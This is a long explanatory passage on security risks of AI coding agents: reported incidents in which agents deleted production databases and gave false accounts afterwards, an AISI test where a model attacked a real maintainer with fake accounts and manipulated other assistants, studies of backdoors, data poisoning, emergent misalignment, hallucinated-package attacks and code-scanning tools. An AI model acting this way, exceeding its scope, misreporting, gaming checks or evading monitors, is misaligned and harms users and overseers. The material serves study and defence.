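Statements like these describe events, such as which command ran, and also give reasons for them. Anyone with the logs can check the events, but the logs can't confirm the reasons. Like the explanations agents gave for their own vulnerable code, the list of broken rules may be only a plausible account that the agent put together afterwards from what was already in the conversation.

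The wording of the rule quoted in the PocketOS reply supports this reading. The rule prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool that programmers use to track changes to their code, unless the user had requested them. The agent had instead sent a web request to a hosting company. Any sensible person would extend the rule to that case, and the model did so in its reply, after the deletion. That doesn't show that the rule influenced the model's output before the deletion.

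The Replit agent that said it had panicked also gave false information about the rollback. Lemkin told Fortune that the lesson was to challenge what the agent said about the deletion. Controlled experiments, like the paired coding tasks, are a better guide to why an agent did something than its own explanation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran such experiments after a more serious incident.

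### The AISI incident

In July 2026 AISI was testing how well models could break into computer systems. It asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work were off. AISI also hadn't told the models to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was not at all surprised that agents attacked real targets under these conditions.

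Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to manipulate other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

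AISI had asked for an attack, but only on the simulated network. In the two accidents, a command hit the wrong target, whereas here the harmful step was a way of completing the task. During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

### Replaying the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. When an agent's conversation grows too long, its software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue. Another program simulated the responses to the model's commands, so nothing reached the internet.

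When the researchers added about four statements and asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they let it continue the task instead, it attacked as often as before. Even with 16 added statements, it continued the attack in every sample.

Adding a section headed DO NOT ATTACK had a much larger effect, and the model then continued in only 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 31%. The section was also in a summary, whereas developers usually put such rules in the main instructions, where a model may follow them more reliably.

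Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Even so, the result is another reason to distrust confessions, because what a model says about an action when asked can be a poor guide to what it does during a task.

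Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engages in motivated reasoning, meaning that it favours whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers also keep. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

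That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer really was a person, so bad arguments would tend to point towards "simulated" whatever caused them. A fairer test would include cases where the careless conclusion stops the task. But two other findings also support the hypothesis. Mythos 5 made these errors more often than less capable Anthropic models, and as the task went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't justify this.

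### Measured rates

We can't tell from incidents how often agents do such things, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing happened. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore built 100 simulated security challenges and tested eight models on them. Each challenge began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether the model then attacked someone outside the challenge.

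| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for stopping in other runs, according to its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
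| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but their behavior differed. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't see a workable way to attack, so it might do worse where an attack is easier. Opus 5.5 was the only model that never developed and tested an attack on an outsider.

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently in real use, so Järviniemi and colleagues are not confident that better training explains the improvement. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is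 right. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the responses to its commands were fabricated, and it might have acted differently on the real internet.

The 60% rate for Mythos 5 comes from hacking exercises with the safeguards off and a history of failed attempts, so it is weak evidence about everyday programming. Agents may be most likely to do damage when the usual way to finish a task is blocked. The agent at Replit had just received empty results, the one at PocketOS had run into mismatched credentials, and the summaries in AISI's scenarios described failed attempts. Three examples can't establish this, but a developer could test it by giving agents the same job with and without an obstacle.

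Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts from testing and training and found no other case as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because most of those transcripts offered no real system to damage. The first stage of the scan found signs of internet access, such as web addresses, in only 9.2 million. Scans can also miss cases. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts left out the records containing the fourth incident.

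The system card for Claude Mythos, a predecessor of Mythos 5, gives a rate closer to ordinary work. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, a second-hand summary, reports that in a test of destructive actions on production systems, the final version attempted one in 0.3% of cases. It was also less destructive than Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS accident.

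If cases are independent, an agent with a 0.3% rate has an even chance of making at least one destructive attempt in about 230 cases. A busy company could reach that number quickly if its ordinary work resembles the test cases, but might almost never reach it otherwise. According to the same summary, as people give better models more access and check them less, failures can become rarer on average while each one does more damage.

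### Limiting the damage

Written instructions are the easiest safeguard to add, and AISI's DO NOT ATTACK experiment suggests that a direct prohibition can help a great deal. But a few attacks still went ahead, and Lemkin's eleven warnings didn't prevent the deletion at Replit. An instruction changes how likely a model is to output a harmful command but can't stop the command once the model has output it, so the other safeguards have to work outside the model.

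Isolation keeps the agent away from anything valuable. Replit introduced it after Lemkin's accident. According to its documentation, the agent's sessions now use a development database while the published application uses another, so future development changes don't directly modify live data. A mistaken deletion then removes test records rather than live data. The network and the software have to enforce the isolation, because an instruction in the prompt can't. In the four incidents that Anthropic examined, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

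When a job requires access to a live system, limited credentials reduce the damage a mistake can do. A read-only token can't delete data, and a token for one project can't affect others. The PocketOS case also shows that an agent's access includes any credentials it can find. Crane never gave the agent the token for this job, but the token was in a file on a machine the agent could search. Railway now encourages people to connect agents through a browser login. Abdelwahab explains that this gives the agent short-lived access to chosen projects and leaves no token on disk.

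A confirmation step blocks a dangerous command until a person approves it. Prisma, which makes database software, describes a version of its tool that refuses the most destructive commands from agents it detects until a human consents. This works only if the agent uses the tool and the tool detects the agent. At PocketOS, the request went directly to Railway's API, which bypassed the delay that protected users of the website. Prisma argues that software should make the catastrophic action impossible to start, and that a better warning isn't enough.

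The content of an approval request also matters. If the agent at PocketOS had asked for permission to delete a staging volume, Crane might well have agreed. A useful request would have stated that the volume held the production database. That information has to come from the hosting company's records, because the agent's description may contain the mistake the check is meant to catch. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. An agent could easily type the name, so a text message to the owner's phone is a better barrier, provided the agent can't read it.

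Automated monitoring can replace a person, but it has a similar weakness if it relies on the model's stated reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed a related incident because Mythos 5's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. UK AISI reported in August that it discovered its own incident when a security system monitoring network traffic flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes.

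Backups are the only one of these safeguards that helps after a deletion has gone through. The credential that can delete the original must not have access to them. Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and also delays the removal of backups. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, its checkpoints save a project's code and connected databases together. A delay helps only if someone notices the loss in time, and an old backup lacks any data added since it was made, which is why PocketOS's customers were missing three months of bookings.

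A company can restore a deleted table from a backup, but a backup can't reverse effects outside the system, such as a stolen password or a fraudulent message that a stranger has already read. Preventing actions like Mythos 5's requires cutting off or filtering the agent's internet access beforehand. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

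## Can harmful behaviour be planted in generated code?

Nobody had tampered with the agents at Replit and PocketOS. But models learn from text and code that anyone can publish, so an attacker may be able to change how a model behaves by adding material to its training data. This is called data poisoning, and it can create a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger the model works normally, so a benchmark would probably not reveal the backdoor.

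### Early experiments

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked two systems that suggested code as a programmer typed, one based on OpenAI's early model GPT-2. They either added a few files to the public code the system trained on or retrained the finished model directly. They aimed to make the system suggest an insecure option, such as the old encryption mode ECB, wherever a programmer had a choice. ECB encrypts identical blocks of data identically, so patterns in the original remain visible.

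One attack on the GPT-2 system raised the chance that its first suggestion would be ECB from 0% to 100%. Another, aimed at a single project, raised the chance to 73% in that project, while the system almost never suggested ECB first in other projects. Programmers were already choosing ECB by mistake, so the suggestion wouldn't have looked strange.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write vulnerable code when the prompt stated a certain year, then tested whether safety training removed this backdoor. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the behaviour could survive standard safety training, including training designed to draw out unsafe behaviour and correct it. In some cases, this last kind of training taught the models to recognise the trigger better, so they looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor. The researchers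 planted the backdoors themselves, so their experiment doesn't show that an outsider could do it.

### The 250-document study

An outsider can publish documents but can't control how many others the developer collects. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would be a huge amount of text. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data.

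The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. In the largest model's training data, those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. Training on far more clean text did not protect the larger models.

The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which Souly and colleagues chose because they could measure it without further training. The result is weak evidence about vulnerable code, because a user would notice gibberish at once, while a planted vulnerability has to fit into a working program. Anthropic writes in its own account of the study that it's unclear whether the result extends to code backdoors, which earlier work had found harder to plant.

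The study also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

### From gibberish to harmful commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues did include the later training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a harmful command when it encountered the trigger.

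| Model size | Prompts that produced the harmful command, first type of trigger | Second type of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tasks. Training on clean data did not remove the backdoor, and larger models were more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but the largest model they tested had only 4 billion parameters.

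The 92.7% is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, not the share of attempts that did. If every attempt had the same chance of producing the command, that chance would be quite small.

```
1 − (1 − p)^32 = 0.927,   so p ≈ 0.08
```

If some prompts work better than others, the average chance per attempt is higher than 8%. Counting this way is reasonable because an attacker who can wait for many users to meet the trigger may need only one success, but it doesn't mean the agent obeyed the trigger nine times out of ten.

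The attack also took far more than 250 documents, since poisoning 0.1% of the data required about 500,000. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500, using the second type of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command for 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Together, the two studies therefore don't show that 250 documents can make an agent act against its user.

Even this backdoor only had to reproduce one memorised command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent add subtle vulnerabilities suited to each project it edits. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) got models to write vulnerable code in up to 95% of cases where the trigger was present, but they did this by retraining open models directly. An attacker using that method would have to persuade people to download the altered model.

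The safeguards for agents that make mistakes also help against backdoors like Hu and colleagues'. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to output the harmful command before the command can run, so isolation or a confirmation step can still stop the attack. These safeguards are less effective against a planted vulnerability, because the agent only has to save an ordinary-looking file.

### Looking for a backdoor

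A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data and doesn't know what trigger to look for. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a scanner that needs neither the training data nor the trigger. It gives the model harmless, unfinished programs and looks for code structures that recur across the completions. Another language model then judges whether these structures contain a vulnerability. In tests on 117 models, CodeScan was right more than 97% of the time.

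The user has to tell CodeScan which types of vulnerability to look for, and the tests covered only three. If poisoned models are rare, most of the models that even an accurate scanner flags can be clean. Suppose a scanner is wrong about 3% of clean models and 3% of poisoned ones, and one public model in 1,000 is poisoned. It would flag about 31 of every 1,000 models, and about 30 of those would be clean.

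False alarms were a much bigger problem for the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). It labelled four of five backdoored models correctly, but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious".

### Triggers that nobody planted

A model can also behave as if it had a backdoor when nobody has attacked it. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) reports that these "natural" backdoors are widespread in code models trained on ordinary datasets. If a piece of text appears with one answer unusually often in the data, the model can learn to give that answer whenever the text appears. The study attributes the problem mainly to biased data and less to the training procedure. Trigger-like behaviour therefore isn't proof of sabotage, which matters when interpreting a widely reported finding about a Chinese model.

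*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied a phrase, irrelevant to the task, that described who the code was for. It used 121 variations, including one with no added phrase, and the model answered each task five times for each variation. Another language model judged whether the code was vulnerable.

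With no added phrase in the prompt, 19% of the answers were vulnerable. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though these rates work out to an increase of 43%, or about eight percentage points.

That one comparison is fairly weak evidence. The 27.2% is 68 of 250 answers (50 tasks, each answered five times). If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large in one or two of the 120 other variations. CrowdStrike also writes that mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, made the code significantly less secure. That would be stronger evidence, but the 27.2% is the only rate it gives for prompts with these mentions.

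In a separate test, CrowdStrike asked the model for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The model produced a working site with a page for managing user accounts, but anyone could open that page without logging in. Every repeated attempt also had severe flaws. Websites for a football fan club had flaws too, though CrowdStrike describes those as much less severe.

If the effect is real, there are several possible causes:

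- DeepSeek could have trained the model to sabotage certain users. CrowdStrike considers this unlikely, and nothing in its results requires it.
- Training the model to follow Chinese political rules could have had a side effect. The model may have learned to associate these groups with negative responses, which then affected its code. CrowdStrike finds this plausible.
- The association could have come from the pretraining data, as a natural backdoor.
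- The judging model could have been stricter with code that mentioned political subjects. It agreed with a human on 91% of 85 answers, but that doesn't rule out a bias of this kind.

The model's refusals give some support to the second explanation. It declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the program in detail in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the model without any outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself. But a model can learn to refuse some requests without learning to write worse code. Researchers could test the fourth explanation by attacking the running programs, as LSCBench does, so that no judge sees the political words.

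### What insecure code can teach a model

The side effect CrowdStrike refers to is called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow task changes its behaviour in unrelated areas. In the best-known example, Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, as reported in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026). In each task, a user asked for help and the answer was code containing a vulnerability, with no warning or explanation.

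Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that a user who was tired of their husband hire a hitman. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. After the same training, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

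The researchers trained other models for comparison. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, so extra training on code in general wasn't the cause. In the most informative comparison, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it. In an earlier report of the work, *Emergent Misalignment*, the user explained that the code was for a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned.

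The vulnerable code was the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. In the first version the assistant harmed a user who trusted it, and in the second it did what the user wanted. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers spread to other subjects.

It's less clear why the effects of this training spread so widely. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn to misbehave only in the narrow area it was trained on, but this required adding a term to the loss. General misalignment gave a lower loss and was more stable, so ordinary training tended to produce it.

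These results don't show that the flawed code in normal pretraining data makes models malicious. Every example in Betley and colleagues' dataset was insecure code given in answer to a request for help, whereas public code mixes good and bad programs and usually isn't part of a conversation.

Testers can't rely on alarming answers to ordinary questions to reveal that a model has been trained to write vulnerable code. When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger, it was misaligned only when the trigger was present. A tester who didn't know the trigger would see neither the insecure code nor the alarming answers.

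### Packages that don't exist

An attacker may not need to change the model to plant harmful code. Programmers often install packages of ready-made code from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, by running a command with the package's name. Models sometimes invent a plausible package name. If no such package exists, the command normally fails, but if an attacker has registered the name, it installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

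Slopsquatting works because models often invent the same package names repeatedly. TechRadar's *"Slopsquatting" attacks are using AI-hallucinated names resembling popular libraries to spread malware* quotes a finding that 58% of invented names appeared more than once in ten runs. Despite its headline, the article says there were no confirmed attacks at the time.

The standard baseline for how often models name packages that don't exist comes from Spracklen and colleagues, who generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

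*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gave the same requests to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November.

| Model | Share of named packages that were invented | Share of answers with at least one invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
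| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini's figure in the last column is low partly because the model declined or gave no usable code for almost a third of the requests. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, had a rate far below the 2024 average for open models. The commercial models had hardly improved on their predecessors. The best 2024 model, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.6%, the same as the best of these five.

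Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates, from 4.6% to 6.1%, which still appear in some news coverage. The main error came from packages that programmers install under one name and import under another. For example, a Python programmer installs `scikit-learn` but writes `import sklearn`, and a simple check can mistake `sklearn` for an invented package. If the 2024 figures contain the same error, the commercial models' real improvement was even smaller.

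These rates may not apply to the best agents of late 2026. Churilov tested models without tools, while an agent can look a package up before using it. An agent also gets an error when an installation fails and can try something else, but the installation won't produce that error if an attacker has registered the name.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, among others. A malicious package registered under one of these names could reach users of several companies' models, though the registries block some names. More than half of the 104 differ by one character from the name of a real package.

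### Who registers the names?

Most invented package names stay unregistered. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 (1.1%) within about six months. One of those packages contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Some may belong to researchers who wanted to keep the names away from attackers.

The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the tests, although the registries had removed the malware.

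Several of the best-known cases were harmless demonstrations. According to Aikido, a security company, a researcher called Lanyado registered an invented package name, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Alibaba had copied the command to install it into the instructions for one of its public projects. In January 2026, Aikido's Charlie Eriksen registered `react-codeshift`, a name that models had apparently formed by combining those of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. DZone, a website for programmers, reports that the name spread to 237 GitHub repositories as people copied and modified instructions for agents. The npm registry then recorded agents trying to install it.

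In July, researchers showed that they could use invented names to run their own code through AI assistants (Kovacs, 2026, *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*). Nine platforms were susceptible, according to *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked* (Cawley, 2026).

Criminals have used similar methods, though it's harder to tell how much the models contributed. DZone describes a malicious package called `unused-imports`, whose name is easily confused with the real `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that attackers published almost 800 malicious packages on npm in 48 hours in August 2026. Their names resembled those that models invent. But a plausible name can also fool a person typing from memory, so a malicious package alone doesn't show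 that anyone found it through a model. Investigators would have to trace an infection back to a model's answer.

A campaign called PromptMink seems to have targeted models more directly. 張 (2026) links it to North Korean hackers and dates its start to September 2025 in the Taiwanese news article *幽靈依賴* ("Phantom Dependencies"). The attackers published packages with documentation designed to make models recommend them. The attack doesn't depend on the model inventing anything, because the packages exist and appear useful.

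Checking that a package exists therefore gives little protection. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the wrong names they produced were already on PyPI, as poor-quality placeholders or lookalikes. A company can instead restrict its agents to packages that someone has already reviewed, but this causes a delay whenever an agent needs a new one.

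## Which automated checks find the flaws?

A list of approved packages controls the outside code an agent brings in, but the code the agent writes itself still needs checking. Agents produce code faster than people can read it, so developers also rely on automated checks. The main ones are static analysis, security tests, fuzzing, formal verification and review by a language model.

### False alarms and missed flaws

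A check can wrongly flag safe code (a false positive) or pass vulnerable code (a false negative). Suppose a tool checks 100 programs, 20 of which are vulnerable.

| | Vulnerable | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable. Recall is the share of vulnerable programs that the tool flags. The false positive rate is the share of safe programs that the tool flags.

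```
precision           = 15 / 25 = 60%
recall              = 15 / 20 = 75%
false positive rate = 10 / 80 = 12.5%
```

A tool that flagged programs at random would have a precision of about 20%, because 20% of the programs are vulnerable. An alert is evidence that a program is vulnerable only if the tool's precision is above 20%.

Precision falls when real cases are rare, as it does with scanners for poisoned models. If only 2 of the 100 programs were vulnerable, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 11%. In many studies, a third or more of the programs are vulnerable, so a company with mostly sound code should expect lower precision than those studies report.

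### Static analysis

The simplest static analysis tools look for patterns in code. Bandit converts a Python program into a syntax tree and runs a set of checks on it, while Semgrep's rules resemble the code they search for. A rule for SQL injection might match any database call whose command is built by joining strings. It would flag the shop's customer lookup, but also the same line in a program whose surnames come from a fixed list, because the rule doesn't check where the value came from.

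Data-flow tracking looks for places where outside input can reach an operation that is dangerous with untrusted input. GitHub's CodeQL converts a program into a database that includes a graph of how values move through the code. A query then searches for a path from the source, where the input enters, to the sink, the dangerous operation.

In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, for example, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) asked seven AI tools for a web page that returns an image whose name appears in the page's address. The code from Google's Gemini added the name to a folder path and opened whatever file resulted, so a visitor could request files outside the folder. CodeQL flagged this flaw. The code from IBM's watsonx used a library function that rejects names leading outside the folder, and CodeQL correctly did not flag it.

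Data-flow tracking works only if the tool recognises the operations that matter, and large projects often wrap standard operations in their own functions. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeQL on 50 known memory leaks, where a program fails to release memory it has reserved. CodeQL found three of them at first, and 28 after the researchers gave it a list of the functions each project uses to reserve and release memory.

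Other flaws contain no pattern for a check to match. For example, a page that should require a login but doesn't may have no line that looks dangerous. Morkonda and colleagues looked for twelve CWE classes, and CodeQL's queries found no instance of six of them, including missing authentication. Three of those six had no query.

### Two tools against human labels

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) measured how often static analyzers are right. It used 1,080 Python samples that GPT-4o wrote for 108 tasks, each designed to invite one CWE class of flaw. GPT-4o had already criticised and revised the code. One reviewer labelled whether each sample contained the flaw its task was designed to invite. A second reviewer independently labelled one sample per task, and their agreement was very high.

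The reviewers judged 61% of the samples secure, while Semgrep passed 60% and CodeQL 80%. Semgrep's results on individual samples differed from the reviewers' judgments more than the similar overall rates suggest.

| A sample counts as flagged if | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL flags it | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep flags it | 54% | 52% |
| Both flag it | 30% | 76% |
| Either flags it | 58% | about 50% |

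The last row follows from the other three. Semgrep flagged about the right number of samples because its errors nearly cancelled. It flagged roughly 210 safe samples and missed roughly 190 vulnerable ones. Requiring both tools to agree gives fewer false alarms but misses 70% of the flaws. Counting an alert from either tool still misses 42%.

Firouzi and Ghafari also report that 65% of Semgrep's results and 61% of CodeQL's matched the human labels. Those figures don't fit the rest of their data, which imply about 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL. For comparison, a tool that flagged no samples would have matched the labels 61% of the time.

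The labels cover one class of flaw per sample, one model and one language. But the result is a reason for caution about any study that scores generated code with a single static analysis tool, since the choice of tool can largely decide the outcome. Dai, Xu and Tao (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, ran three tools on the same set of programs from a small Qwen model. CodeQL rated 99% of them secure, Bandit 75% and Bearer 65%. They also checked 44 programs from another model by hand, and the static tools had missed flaws in 12 to 19 of them.

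### Do alerts point to code that attackers can exploit?

In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (November 2026), Lunghi, Djire and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on working Python programs from three benchmarks and compared the alerts with security results that didn't depend on static analysis. Two of the benchmarks test or attack each program to determine whether it is secure. The third, RiskyPy, uses a language model's judgement, which the researchers compared with human labels. These are the results for code by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

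| Benchmark | Working programs that were insecure | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% |

On SecEvalPlus, the tools missed almost all the flaws because many have no pattern for the tools to match. On BaxBench, the programs they flagged were slightly less likely to be exploitable than working programs in general, so alerts did not help identify exploitable programs.

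The 93.8% recall on RiskyPy is weak evidence that these tools are good at finding flaws, because the benchmark includes only tasks where one of them had flagged a model's solution. The tools also flagged about 90% of all the working programs, safe or not, so they could hardly have missed many flaws.

Lunghi and colleagues also gave models alerts, either while they wrote code or after they finished. In all 12 comparisons on RiskyPy, this significantly raised the share of programs that worked and triggered no alerts, but the separate security judgement showed a significant gain in only two. Removing an alert can leave the flaw in place. Similarly, models trained on static analysis scores earned higher rewards while their code got worse.

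Following an alert can also break a program. The BaxBench tasks require a server to accept connections from other machines, but Semgrep has a rule against the setting that allows this. Models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although their instructions gave priority to the task.

### Attacking the running program

A security test needs a way to recognise a successful attack. If a surname crafted as an attack makes the shop's lookup return records it shouldn't, the tester has an input that proves the flaw is real, at least on that machine.

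A failed attack is only weak evidence that a program is secure. In one test in *Broken by Default*, Python 3.12 blocked an attack that the generated program had done nothing to prevent, so the same program might be vulnerable on another version. An attack can also fail because it needed a different input, or a database that the test machine didn't have.

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) used attacks to find flaws that static analysis had missed. They collected 1,355 Python samples from three security datasets and set aside the 701 that Bandit or Semgrep flagged. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, read the remaining 654 and listed 394 suspected flaws in 235 of them. An agent running on the same model wrote an attack for each suspected flaw and ran it in a container with no network access. A flaw counted as confirmed if at least three of five runs demonstrated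 it.

| Result | Suspected flaws |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 120 |
| Partly confirmed | 20 |
| Not triggered | 208 |
| Inconclusive | 46 |

The confirmed flaws were in 83 files, or 12.7% of those that had passed static analysis. Including the partly confirmed flaws brings the total to 95 files, or 14.5%.

These percentages don't measure how much statically clean code is exploitable. The true share in this collection could be higher, because the agent never attacked the 419 files in which the model reported no flaws. But 106 of the 120 confirmed flaws came from RedCode, a dataset of deliberately risky code. In SecurityEval, the dataset closest to ordinary programming tasks, the agent confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected flaws.

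Using one model for both steps may also have inflated the count. The agent confirmed all 29 suspected flaws in two classes involving weak random numbers. As Pourleyli and colleagues point out, confirming these often means showing only that a program uses an ordinary random number generator, which the model can recognise from the same line of code in both steps. Whether an attacker could benefit depends on how the program uses the numbers, since predictable ones are dangerous in a password reset link but harmless in a dice game.

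Running attacks is also slow. Static analysis of all 1,355 files took 77 seconds, while the two model stages took almost 29 hours on about half as many files.

### Fuzzing

A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for failures. A small piece of code called a harness turns the fuzzer's data into inputs the program can accept. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input reaches. They keep the inputs that reach new code and alter them slightly to make new ones, which gradually reach deeper into the program.

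Fuzzing can find a flaw without anyone knowing in advance which input triggers it. A fuzzer that sent random text to the shop's lookup would probably include an apostrophe before long and cause a database error. However, someone has to define what counts as a failure. Crashes and freezes are easy to detect, but the test harness won't flag a page that returns another customer's record unless it includes a rule against doing so.

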